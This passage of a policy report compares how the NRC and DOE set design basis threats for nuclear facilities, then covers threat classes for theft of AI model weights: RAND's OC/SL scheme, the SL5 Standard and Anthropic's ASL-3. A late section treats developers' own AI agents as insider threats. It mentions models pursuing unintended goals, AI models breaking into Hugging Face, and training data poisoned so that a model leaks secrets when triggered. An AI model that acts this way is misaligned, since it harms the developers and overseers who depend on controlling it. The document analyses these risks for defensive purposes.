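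| Attacks on shipments of spent fuel | Left them to a separate order and a planned rule |
| Emergency planning around plants | Left it to other orders and programmes |
| Theft of nuclear material | Kept a separate DBT for theft, which does not apply to power plants |

Most of this was already in force. The NRC said the new rule applied generally what it had ordered existing plants to do in April 2003, adjusted for experience since then. The clearest addition after the public saw the draft was a cyber attack. One commenter had asked that independent experts assess the plants' computers and that the DBT reflect their findings. The NRC agreed to add a cyber attack to the list.

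The rule also left out quantities and details such as specific weapons and ammunition, which are in restricted papers called adversary characteristics documents. The NRC treats these as guidance, so it can revise them without another public rulemaking as long as the changes fit the wording of the rule. Some commenters called this secret rulemaking. The industry also objected and wanted the documents made part of the rule so that companies would have a say when the details changed. The NRC refused, partly because doing so might have forced it to disclose them.

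It did show the drafts to the Nuclear Energy Institute and to two states, New Jersey and Illinois, which had the necessary clearance. It said it had done this to help plants plan their defences, and that it had received no private comments on the rule. Members of the public could still ask for more attackers or bigger bombs, but they couldn't know whether they were asking for more than the plants already had to withstand.

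### Nineteen hijackers or four groups?

The NRC received 919 comments, nearly all from individuals. Several objected that the NRC did not require plants to defend against nineteen attackers, the number of hijackers in September 2001. Others wanted protection against several large groups, with up to two dozen skilled attackers.

The staff had argued in 2003 that the hijackers were four separate cells. In 2007 the NRC pointed out that the government's terrorism report for 2001 described four separate but coordinated hijackings. The NRC also acknowledged that the FBI had counted them as one act by four coordinated teams. Neither description shows how many people a future group would send to one power plant.

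The NRC said it had not relied on that distinction alone. Its analysts studied the size of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including the few very large ones, and compared the results with earlier studies to look for trends. They also looked separately at the few attacks on protected sites and at terrorists' training manuals on armed assaults. This partly answers the objection that attacks on soft targets are a poor guide to an attack on a nuclear plant.

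As in 2003, though, the data gave a range, and somebody still had to choose a number within it. The NRC ended its reply to those who wanted nineteen with "No action required", and it has not disclosed the number it chose.

The new rule did change how the attackers might operate. The old rule for sabotage referred to "several persons" and did not require plants to defend against more than one group. The new one requires plants to prepare for one group at a single entrance, several groups at several entrances, and individuals acting separately or alongside groups. This can make the guards' job harder even if the total number of attackers stays the same, because they have to cover several entrances and still be able to concentrate at one.

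Commenters also asked what the NRC meant by attacks that a private security force could "reasonably be expected to defend" against. The commissioners again declined to define it, saying, much as Reyes had told GAO a year earlier, that detailed criteria would restrict their judgement. They did explain that guards could generally use only weapons available to civilians, so the NRC thought it unreasonable to assume an attacker whom only military weapons could stop. It still expected guards to resist stronger attackers, though less and less effectively.

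Under this approach, the attacker a site must defend against depends partly on which weapons the law lets its guards carry. The 2005 Act let the NRC allow guards more powerful weapons, and the NRC accepted that better-equipped guards could justify a stronger DBT later. That authority could eventually affect the DBT more than the twelve factors, which the commissioners only had to consider.

### Why the rule left out aircraft

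About 820 of the comments supported a barrier against aircraft. The Committee to Bridge the Gap had proposed surrounding the important buildings with steel beams and cables, set far enough away to break up an airliner before it hit them. Supporters called this a "beamhenge". Some commenters also wanted no-fly zones and anti-aircraft weapons.

The concern was reasonable. Holt and Andrews (2008) explained in *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* that engineers had not analysed deliberate crashes by large, fuelled airliners when they set the design requirements for existing reactors. Al Qaeda had also considered a nuclear plant as a target for the 2001 attacks. Industry representatives replied that the plants are small, low targets, and that an aircraft that got through the outer containment would probably not reach the reactor vessel.

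The NRC gave two reasons for its refusal. The first was that shooting down an airliner requires military weapons such as ground-based missiles. A company would need time to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire, and could hurt people living nearby. The NRC therefore left protection against airliner attacks to the armed forces, the aviation authorities and airport security.

That argument is convincing against giving missiles to a power company but much weaker against a steel barrier, which a company could build and which would work without anyone's permission. The NRC's case against the barrier relied on its second reason, that plants could already limit the damage. The agency had ordered plants in 2002 to prepare for the loss of large areas to explosions or fire, and had added measures in 2006. Its engineering studies of a limited number of plants found that a crash was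 unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

In February 2009 the NRC announced a rule requiring applicants for new reactors to assess how their designs would withstand the impact of a large airliner. Westinghouse had already proposed lining the concrete containment of its AP1000 reactor with steel plates, inside and out. The NRC still classed a large aircraft's impact as beyond the DBT, and said the new design features added a margin above what safety required.

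### How far a court would review the choice

Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and the state of New York challenged the rule, with support from California. In July 2009 the Ninth Circuit rejected the challenge by a 2–1 vote in *Public Citizen v. NRC*.

The judges could overturn the rule only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", not because they would have chosen a different attacker. The rule would fail that test if, for instance, the NRC had ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or given an explanation that contradicted the evidence. The judges also deferred to the NRC's reading of its own regulations unless it was plainly wrong. The majority quoted an earlier ruling by another appeals court, which had upheld the NRC's "considered conclusion", "right or wrong", that other agencies were dealing with attacks from the air.

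The majority held that the 2005 Act required the NRC to consider air attacks, but not to include them in the DBT. The first factor on Congress's list was "the events of September 11, 2001", which the NRC could not simply copy into a rule as a threat. The judges therefore did not read the list as mandatory additions, and Congress would have to say so explicitly if it wanted a particular attacker in the DBT.

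The majority also accepted the NRC's distinction between aircraft and trucks. Guards can fight the people who arrive in a truck, but an airliner is itself the weapon and leaves no crew to fight. The challengers replied that the NRC had required barriers against truck bombs since 1994, and that a barrier does not fight anyone either. The court's answer depended on a legal distinction between two kinds of requirement:

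- **Adequate protection** is the minimum that the law demands. The NRC may accept some risk in setting it, but may not consider cost.
- **Additional protection** is optional. The NRC may weigh its cost against the benefit.

The NRC had added truck bombs in 1994 as protection beyond the minimum, so that decision did not prove that the minimum included barriers against aircraft.

The same distinction explains why the commission insisted in 2007 that cost had played no part in setting the DBT, since its lawyers could not have defended the rule otherwise. The challengers suspected that "reasonable" meant affordable. The court found no evidence of this, and thought there could be practical limits on keeping a private "standing army" at a power plant. But the case was about aircraft, and the judges did not examine the weapons that the commissioners had removed in 2003. That year the NRC had asked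 companies for cost estimates, and one commissioner had supported including a weapon partly because he thought the defence affordable. The 2007 rule also allowed relative cost to be considered in the restricted guidance, as one factor in how plants should meet a requirement.

Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on aircraft. He accepted the test of what a private force could reasonably do, but thought the NRC had not explained why the plants would be safe. Apart from the NRC's own secret studies, every study in the record warned that some plants might not withstand an airliner crash. One, by the Argonne National Laboratory, described a possible sequence of events ending in "serious damage if not total meltdown". The NRC had not mentioned or rebutted these studies. It also had not explained why a truck bomb was dangerous enough to need a barrier when an airliner was not.

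Thomas seems to have the better argument. The older studies may have been out of date, and the NRC's newer work may have been good enough to outweigh them, but the NRC should have explained that. Secrecy did not fully excuse the NRC, since judges can read restricted documents in private, and Thomas noted that it had not offered its studies even in redacted form. Still, if his view had prevailed, the court would probably have sent the rule back for a better explanation, and the NRC could then have given one and left aircraft out again.

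In 1968, a court had let the NRC's predecessor disregard enemy attack and sabotage almost entirely when judging whether a plant was safe. The Ninth Circuit majority thought the NRC no longer had such broad discretion, because it had since adopted DBTs and Congress had told it what to consider. The NRC therefore has to address these threats, but it still has wide freedom to decide which ones plants must defend against.

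### When the government pays for the guards

DOE is a useful comparison because it had access to intelligence similar to the NRC's but had a different relationship with its sites. Contractors run the sites, but DOE funds them from its own budget. Some sites hold material that terrorists could disperse to contaminate the surrounding area, which is also the main danger at a power plant. The NRC's staff had long been committed to comparable protection for comparable facilities.

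In 2006, GAO compared the two agencies' requirements for this kind of sabotage. Both agencies had based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells, and their analyses of past vehicle bombs were similar. But DOE's assumed attacker had several weapons and some other capabilities that the NRC's lacked. The NRC's staff had considered some of the same weapons but dropped them while drafting its requirements. Including them would have required power plants to add substantial security measures.

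DOE required a still stronger defence for nuclear weapons and the material to make them. It called this a graded approach, meaning that sites must defend against a stronger attacker where a successful attack would do more harm. DOE officials told GAO that the theft or detonation of a weapon would be "orders of magnitude" worse than sabotage at a power plant. The NRC also graded its requirements, and made the few private sites that hold bomb material defend against a stronger attacker.

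As a further reason, NRC officials said that thieves have to get into a site and out again with the material, whereas saboteurs who are willing to die only need to get in. A group planning a theft might therefore need more people. If so, grading reflects a difference in the likely attacker as well as a decision to spend more on preventing the worst outcomes.

### Why DOE took almost two years

DOE officials realised soon after September 2001 that their 1999 DBT was obsolete, but they did not replace it until May 2003. GAO explained the delay in a 2004 report to a subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Reform.

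Part of the problem was that the threat assessment came late. DOE traditionally based its DBT on the Postulated Threat, an assessment by the intelligence agencies and the security offices of several departments. These agencies and offices planned to finish the new one by April 2002 but did not release it until January 2003. They had other urgent work after the attacks, and they argued about how large and capable future terrorist groups would be and what resources would be needed to meet them. So officials were already discussing cost while preparing the threat assessment, although the international guidance says to leave cost out at that stage.

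DOE's own procedures also took time. The department sought consensus on policy, typically allowing 60 days for comments and another 60 to resolve disagreements. The security office circulated four official drafts between May 2002 and April 2003, and field offices passed them to the contractors, who could also comment. Only the last draft took account of the finished Postulated Threat. Many officials and contractors found the process laborious. For 21 months, the sites officially had to defend only against the 1999 attacker, although they added guards and checks during that time.

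Officials at all levels told GAO that concern over resources had strongly influenced the 2003 DBT. Some called it the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to defend against. An internal DOE analysis of earlier DBTs had already concluded that budgets, politics and a wish to limit the number of guards appeared to have affected the number of terrorists they assumed.

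Government ownership thus did not remove the conflict between threat and cost. A power company has to persuade a regulator that a defence is too expensive, whereas at DOE the people deciding which attacker to defend against worked for the department that would have to pay. DOE requested $134 million for the new requirements in its 2005 budget, but officials considered the underlying figures unreliable because most sites had not yet worked out what they needed.

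### How DOE's numbers compared with the intelligence estimate

The Postulated Threat described the expected attacker as a small to medium-sized group of well-armed, trained people, with a larger force possible if terrorists thought an important goal required it. DOE had adopted the intelligence estimate exactly in 1999, but in 2003 it required most of its sites to defend only against a weaker attacker than the estimate described.

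Sites with finished nuclear weapons had to defend against a force near the lower end of the estimated range, and other sites with bomb material against a significantly smaller one. DOE was assuming more attackers than it had in 1999, but about as many as in the early 1980s.

DOE's security office defended the lower numbers in three ways, and GAO answered each. Officials believed the Postulated Threat covered only finished weapons, but it also covered the material. They thought its higher numbers described the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, whereas their DBT covered the next five years and applied to sites inside the United States, where terrorists would find it harder to operate. The 1998 estimate had distinguished between attacks at home and abroad, but the intelligence agencies dropped that distinction after September 2001. Finally, the officials said the estimate was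 a reference guide, not a policy they had to follow.

The last point is correct. The Postulated Threat left decisions about acceptable risk to policymakers, and a DBT may reasonably require sites to defend against less than the intelligence estimate describes. But DOE's other two arguments were about what terrorists could do, and on that question it substituted its own experts' judgement for that of the intelligence agencies. DOE would have been clearer if it had accepted the estimate and stated how much of it the sites would not have to meet.

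The graded approach also had a gap. It was meant to reflect the harm an attack could do, but DOE assigned the smaller attacker to some sites with bomb material because they held no finished weapons. Terrorists at these sites might be able to assemble and detonate a crude nuclear device before anyone could stop them. DOE's own inspectors objected that the worst outcome, a nuclear explosion, was the same as at sites with finished weapons, and GAO agreed.

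Some DOE officials and one at the Department of Defense disagreed with grading the attacker at all. They believed that the number of terrorists who might attack is part of the threat, and that officials should not adjust it to suit the target. The NRC's point about thieves and saboteurs partly answers this, since attackers do plan for a particular target. But it does not explain why a group able to build a bomb on the spot would bring fewer people than one stealing a finished weapon.

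Like the NRC, DOE left defense against aircraft to other agencies rather than have guards shoot down airliners, even though it paid for its own guards. It told sites to consider storing material in ways that would limit the damage from a crash, and expected new buildings to include protective features.

### DOE changes its standard again

By May 2004, GAO reported, DOE had agreed to re-examine some of the main assumptions in its year-old DBT. DOE issued another DBT later that year and a third in November 2005. In August 2008 it replaced the 2005 version with the *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008), which is secret apart from its cover page. POGO's *Transforming US Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009) counted this as the fourth new requirement in six years.

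The new policy also changed the requirements. POGO's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* (2008) cited sources who said that requirements would vary more between sites and would fall at some. The trade journalist George Lobsenz thought the policy appeared designed to let DOE reduce protection where it judged the threat less severe. In 2010 GAO found that most sites stopped working towards the 2005 DBT once the new policy came out. Neither the old requirements nor the new ones are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether better intelligence or the cost of meeting the 2005 standard contributed more to the change.

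The cost was high. GAO found that spending on guards and physical security across DOE's nuclear sites rose almost 60 per cent in real terms between 2001 and 2008, to $862 million a year. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California could not easily meet the 2005 standard however much it spent. It held about a ton of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and roughly seven million people lived within 50 miles. According to POGO's *US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, DOE's weapons agency gave the laboratory a waiver.

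DOE could move the target, which most power companies cannot do. As of 2010, it planned to remove the most dangerous material from Livermore by the end of fiscal year 2012, and it was consolidating material elsewhere into fewer, better-protected places. Defending against a stronger attacker costs less when there are fewer sites. DOE later returned to the old name, "design basis threat", in *DOE O 470.3C, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Order*, which is also secret.

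### The same uranium under two regulators

The most direct comparison between the NRC and DOE involves two private factories, in Erwin, Tennessee, and Lynchburg, Virginia, that make fuel for the Navy's reactors. The NRC regulated these factories, which were authorised to hold a combined 50 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, enough for thousands of weapons. DOE's sites held the same kind of material.

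In 2007 GAO reported that DOE and the NRC had different security requirements for weapons-grade material. An opinion article, The Hill's *U.S. Nuclear Sites Lack Security, GAO Confirms*, said private factories had to defend against about half as many attackers as DOE's sites did, and against far less lethal weapons. The numbers are secret, and the claim comes from campaigners for tighter security. POGO's *GAO Report* quotes GAO's finding that the NRC did not believe the Postulated Threat applied to commercial sites. That is hard to justify on the basis of harm, since a bomb made from uranium stolen from a private factory would be just as destructive as one made from uranium stolen from a DOE site.

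GAO recommended a common design basis threat (DBT). According to World Nuclear News' *GAO calls for standardized security at US nuclear sites*, both the NRC and DOE's weapons agency disagreed, and the NRC argued that the two agencies oversaw different types of facility. That difference could justify different fences and guard posts, but it is a weaker reason to expect fewer attackers.

Of the changes in who decided, only the one from the NRC to DOE came with a clearly stronger attacker, both at the fuel factories and in the weapons that saboteurs were assumed to have. Government ownership may not be the whole reason, because DOE's guards were also better armed. They had belt-fed machine guns and grenade launchers by 2010, while the NRC limited its attacker to one that a private force with mostly civilian weapons could be expected to stop.

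## How are the attackers who might steal model weights described and ranked?

The NRC and DOE chose different attackers, but both described them by their numbers, weapons and tactics. People who work on the security of model weights usually rank attackers by their resources instead. Most use the five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. The report also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. Later standards and risk studies have adopted these terms, and some AI companies use them in their promises.

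### The five classes

RAND defines each class by an upper limit on what a single operation can draw on.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Expertise | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Some limited professional experience of information security | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Broadly capable in information security | Personal hacking infrastructure; no access to the company |
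| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | Experienced professionals | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with far fewer resources and significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | Vast infrastructure; state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
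| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | Years ahead of what is publicly known | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the state help in OC4 |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations. A low-priority attempt by a skilled criminal group counts as OC2, and an intelligence service can run OC4 and OC5 operations at the same time. RAND estimates that the leading states can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most.

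The five classes form a single ranking, because each can do whatever the classes below it can. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, since attackers vary separately in money, skill, staff and access. It accepted the loss of detail to make rough comparisons possible.

### Whose judgement the scores rest on

The RAND researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. These range from exploiting software that hasn't been updated to wiretaps, bribery and a military takeover. For each one, they looked for a real case of attackers using it against a digital system. They kept a few that had no public case, either because most of the experts who commented thought the method likely to emerge or because several testified that attackers had used it in secret. The NRC's analysts had been stricter in 2003 about which past attacks counted.

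The researchers then estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each point covers a range of 20 percentage points, from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic security, equivalent to SL1. An attack counts as a success if it makes real progress towards the weights, even if the attacker is still far from obtaining them. The scores also take into account whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk.

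These estimates draw on interviews with 32 experts: six government security specialists, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. They gave initial estimates, commented on draft scores and debated them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are the researchers' sense of where opinion centred, not averages.

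Nearly half the experts therefore worked for companies that would have to pay for the defences. GAO had criticised a similar mixing of roles at the NRC. The overlap matters less here, because RAND's scores don't oblige anyone to spend money, and few outsiders know how AI companies' systems work. It would matter more if a regulator copied the scores into a rule.

The number of attack methods with at least a 60 per cent chance of success against the average company rises with the attacker's class, from none for OC1 to two for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5.

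### How a class becomes a security level

To turn the scores into levels, RAND treated an attack method as feasible for a class of attacker if the score was above 1, and put the defences against that method into the level for the weakest class that could feasibly use it. Each level includes everything required at the levels below. The researchers then adjusted the lists with the experts, for example by adding overlapping defences in case one failed.

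| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences start at, under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding a previously unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribing or otherwise winning over an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Getting the attacker's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
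| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

An OC2 attacker has at most $10,000, a few weeks and no existing access to the company, and RAND puts its chance of succeeding by bribing an employee at no more than 20 per cent. For OC3 the chance is 60 to 80 per cent. OC3's budget is a hundred times larger, which presumably explains part of the increase, but OC3 also includes employees who are already willing to betray the company. OC4 has the same estimated chance as OC3, despite having trained intelligence officers, and OC5's is above 80 per cent.

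Under the rule, defences against bribery start at SL3. At that level, a company gives fewer people access to the weights and makes them work through software that resists copying. It also requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions and runs a programme to detect insider threats. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Defences against planting a spy on the staff start at SL4, because this is harder than bribing an existing employee.

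These scores don't show how well the defences work. RAND gives no figure for the same bribe at a company that has reached SL3. It says only that an SL3 system can "likely" thwart OC3, and is more cautious about the top level, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

A score of 1 can also hide a serious risk. If a single attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts have about a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall likelihood, but it assigns defences based on one attempt at a time. A company with many weak enemies might therefore need a defence that RAND assigns only at a higher level.

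### How this differs from a design basis threat

The NRC specifies its attacker's tools and number of people, so inspectors can assemble a mock attack from the description. A team hired to imitate OC4 would first have to decide what 100 people can do in a year with $10 million. RAND's scores help with part of this by showing which methods each class could probably use, but someone would still have to decide whether, say, a 40 per cent chance of success is enough to include a method.

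RAND also leaves unclear which attacker each score describes. Its note to the table refers to an arbitrary attacker from each class, while its explanation of the scores refers to the attacker in that class who is best at each method. On the second reading, the OC3 column combines a senior researcher's access with a crime syndicate's hacking tools, and the IAEA warns against building an adversary this way.

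Describing attackers by their resources stays useful for longer than listing particular software flaws. Such a list would soon be out of date, because companies fix old flaws and attackers find new ones, whereas ten experienced hackers with several months to work will probably find a flaw they can use. But the same ten people can do more each year, especially with AI to help them, so the attacker RAND describes can get stronger even if RAND's wording stays the same.

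The two schemes also differ in authority. The NRC tells plants which attacker they must be ready for, while RAND sets out what each level would stop and leaves others to decide which level a company must reach. RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It did part of what the IAEA calls threat assessment, but didn't estimate how often each class of attacker would try to steal weights.

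### What later work has changed

RAND has since applied the scheme to the techniques and know-how that developers use to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five classes word for word but creates a separate set of security levels, because a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. A researcher can give away a valuable idea in a short conversation, but could hardly do the same with a terabyte file.

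With advice from 20 experts, the researchers listed 44 attack methods. Six were new, including getting information from former employees, drawing it out of current employees in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts were most worried about human intelligence, meaning the use of people as sources. They also thought that several methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords, were feasible even for OC1, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The researchers combined the experts' yes-or-no ratings into a five-point scale. A high score may therefore reflect agreement among the experts, and shouldn't be read as a probability like the ones given in 2024.

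Other researchers have used these classes more loosely. *Securing AI Model Weights* compares OC2 to a single person, whereas *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which models ordinary cybercrime, uses it for a criminal group of one to three people. The difference is small, but "OC2" may not refer to quite the same attacker in every document.

Further work has addressed the top level, SL5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, proposes a national programme to give the American government and industry the option of SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* offers a design for SL5 data centres that would run finished models but not train them, with limited outside connections and fixed software.

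### The SL5 Standard and the people behind it

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March, is the most detailed attempt to turn an attacker class into requirements. Its requirements are for defending against OC5, with the same 1,000 people, years of work and budget of up to $1 billion. The standard is mainly meant for a developer close to automating AI research, whose models a rival state would badly want to steal or sabotage.

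The draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. Many of these controls leave details for each organisation to fill in. One, for example, requires two authorised people to approve certain actions but doesn't specify which actions. For this control, the draft tells companies to concentrate on operations that involve the protected models or their encryption keys, and it requires at least one of the two people to hold the highest of five vetting levels. It adds similar detail to more than thirty controls, selected because they involve buildings, chips or staff and so take years to prepare.

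A company that followed the draft would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, it would keep the weights in enclaves that run only approved and signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a thief even if the other defences failed. The rooms would have shielding against stray radio signals, and nobody would work in them alone. Data sent between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose it.

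Thiergart and colleagues leave some important details open. They do not set the limit on outgoing data, and they are unsure whether chips with the necessary security features will be available in time. They would let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but ask whether this gives as much assurance as government accreditation. Their draft defines the attacker that SL5 must withstand, but the company would decide which of its models need SL5.

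The SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, produced the draft. According to the task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the group, and its participants come from AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and government. By March 2026 about 100 people were working on the technical side. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, with a note that they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

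No government has imposed the standard, and its stated purpose is to give companies a choice. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page for a research training programme, mentions a next version of the standard and work with NIST and AI companies on voluntary industry standards.

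A small group of people shaped these documents, and some have a commercial interest. Anthropic's deputy head of security also advised on the 2024 report. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote that report, co-founded Irregular (then called Pattern Labs), which sells security tests and assessments to AI companies and governments. The other co-founder, Omer Nevo, contributed to the SL5 draft. In its disclosure statement, *AI Security Priorities* acknowledges that wider security standards could expand Irregular's market. At the NRC, the main commercial pressure came from companies that wanted the rules to assume a weaker attacker, whereas a firm that sells security has a reason to prefer a stronger one. A regulator who relied on these documents should know about that incentive, though it doesn't make the firm's advice wrong.

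Companies are still well short of SL5. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or becoming solid at SL3. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, judged their security broadly equivalent to SL3.

### Does a budget measure skill?

The dollar figures in RAND's attacker classes are probably the least reliable guide to what an attacker can do. RAND points out that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and that one more operation costs a state little because it has already paid for reusable tools.

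An OC4 operation's $10 million budget, divided among 100 people for a year, comes to $100,000 each, which would cover their salaries and little else. Most of what makes the operation dangerous must come from the infrastructure and state help that the definition lists separately, so classifying attackers by budget alone would underrate intelligence services.

One alternative is to score each of an attacker's resources separately. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposed six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang was describing people who might misuse openly published models, but the same attributes would suit thieves. A rich company with no hackers and a brilliant hacker with no money would get different profiles, whereas on RAND's ladder one must rank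 above the other. The IAEA's blank form for a DBT separates its entries similarly.

A single ranking of attackers is still more convenient for setting levels of protection, since no company could build a different level for every combination of six attributes. But a regulator describing the particular attacker that a level has to stop would find separate attributes more useful.

### The gap between OC4 and OC5

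The budget limit rises from $10 million in OC4 to $1 billion in OC5, the top two classes. A $50 million operation therefore belongs in OC5, along with operations that cost up to twenty times as much. RAND doesn't claim that SL4 would stop such an operation, and no developer is known to have reached SL5. A class between OC4 and OC5 would let a regulator require more than SL4 without requiring everything in SL5.

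The evidence is also weakest here. RAND's experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and they disagreed most about spying, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers and other methods outside ordinary hacking. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND reasonably infers that its scores may be too low, since estimates based on detected attacks will miss the most skilful ones, but outsiders have no way to check this.

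RAND counts one leading model that leaked irreversibly, and arguably a second, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. A leak shows that weights can get out, but it is little evidence of what a state could steal from a company trying hard to stop it.

### Insiders who work for a state

RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. This classification fits a disgruntled employee who acts alone. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service has the same access but can also draw on the service's tools, training and patience, so that operation belongs in OC4 or OC5 under RAND's definitions.

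Readers told that SL3 stops "insider threats" may therefore wrongly assume it stops this employee too. A company that promises to stop insiders should say who might be helping them. The NRC's rule is clearer on this point because it lists inside help for an armed group separately from an internal threat.

To vet staff, Thiergart and colleagues propose a long disclosure form, modelled on the one for American security clearances, and interviews for those at the top two vetting levels. But a private company can lawfully consult fewer sources than a government can. The researchers doubt that private vetting is enough against OC5, and suggest that companies may need the government's help. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart had argued that the government's clearance process was too slow for the AI industry, which also depends on many engineers who are not American citizens.

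### Do a developer's own AI agents count as insiders?

AI agents are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers use them to write code and run experiments, and this work can give the agents access to sensitive internal systems. Agents can do some of the same damage as an insider, but they fall outside the usual definition because they are not people.

They also fit RAND's classes badly. The insider in OC3 has a lot of access but much less expertise than a team of professional hackers, while an agent could have both the access and the expertise. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had the hacking skill, but no budget or staff that would place them in one of RAND's classes.

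An outsider could exploit an AI agent without bribing anyone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an attacker could tamper with training data so that a model leaks secrets when triggered. Even without an attacker, a coding assistant with broad access might show employees information they aren't allowed to see.

Thiergart argued in 2025 that developers should treat their models as "novel types of insider threats", partly because a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend. The SL5 draft accepts that such models are a distinct kind of insider but does not yet contain measures specific to them. It argues that the defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against models. The overlap includes the limit on outgoing data, which slows any copying, and the draft's plan to confine AI-run experiments to machines outside the weight enclaves. However, background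 checks and interviews don't carry over to models, and a rule that two parties must approve an action would give little protection if both were copies of the same model.

In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked the study of AI systems that attack their own hosts fifth among the most cost-effective priorities in the field. A description of the attacker that developers must defend model weights against could include the AI agent as a separate characteristic, listing the systems it can reach, the tools it can use and whether an outsider might be directing it.

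## Which attackers do AI companies say they defend against?

RAND left others to decide which level of security a developer must reach. Some developers have decided for themselves, in published policies on how they will handle dangerous models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026, many of them modelled on Anthropic's.

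Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and explains each revision, so outsiders can see which attackers it has added or dropped. It has promised strong protection against criminals and most other private attackers. It once planned to defend against states too as its models became more capable, but since February 2026 it has only recommended that the industry as a whole do so.

### The attackers in the ASL-3 standard

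Until 2026, Anthropic's policy tied security to what a model could do. Once a model reached a certain capability, the company had to have a matching set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL) standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described three levels of security against theft:

- **ASL-2** should stop most opportunistic attackers.
- **ASL-3** should leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". A model needed it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. So did a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.
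- **ASL-4** would protect against theft by states. Anthropic expected to need it for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI development, but it never fully defined the standard.

This was a graded approach like the Department of Energy's. If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 when a model needed it, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, it would delete the weights. It would also stop training any equally or more capable model until the security was ready.

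Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded state programmes that "specifically target us" and about ten private groups that had state-level resources and could build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

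Like RAND's classes, the list describes operations more than organisations, so ASL-3 could cover one attack by an intelligence service and not another. ASL-3 should stop the service if it sends one malicious email to thousands of companies, but Anthropic does not claim that it would stop an attack the service built around its engineers after studying them for six months.

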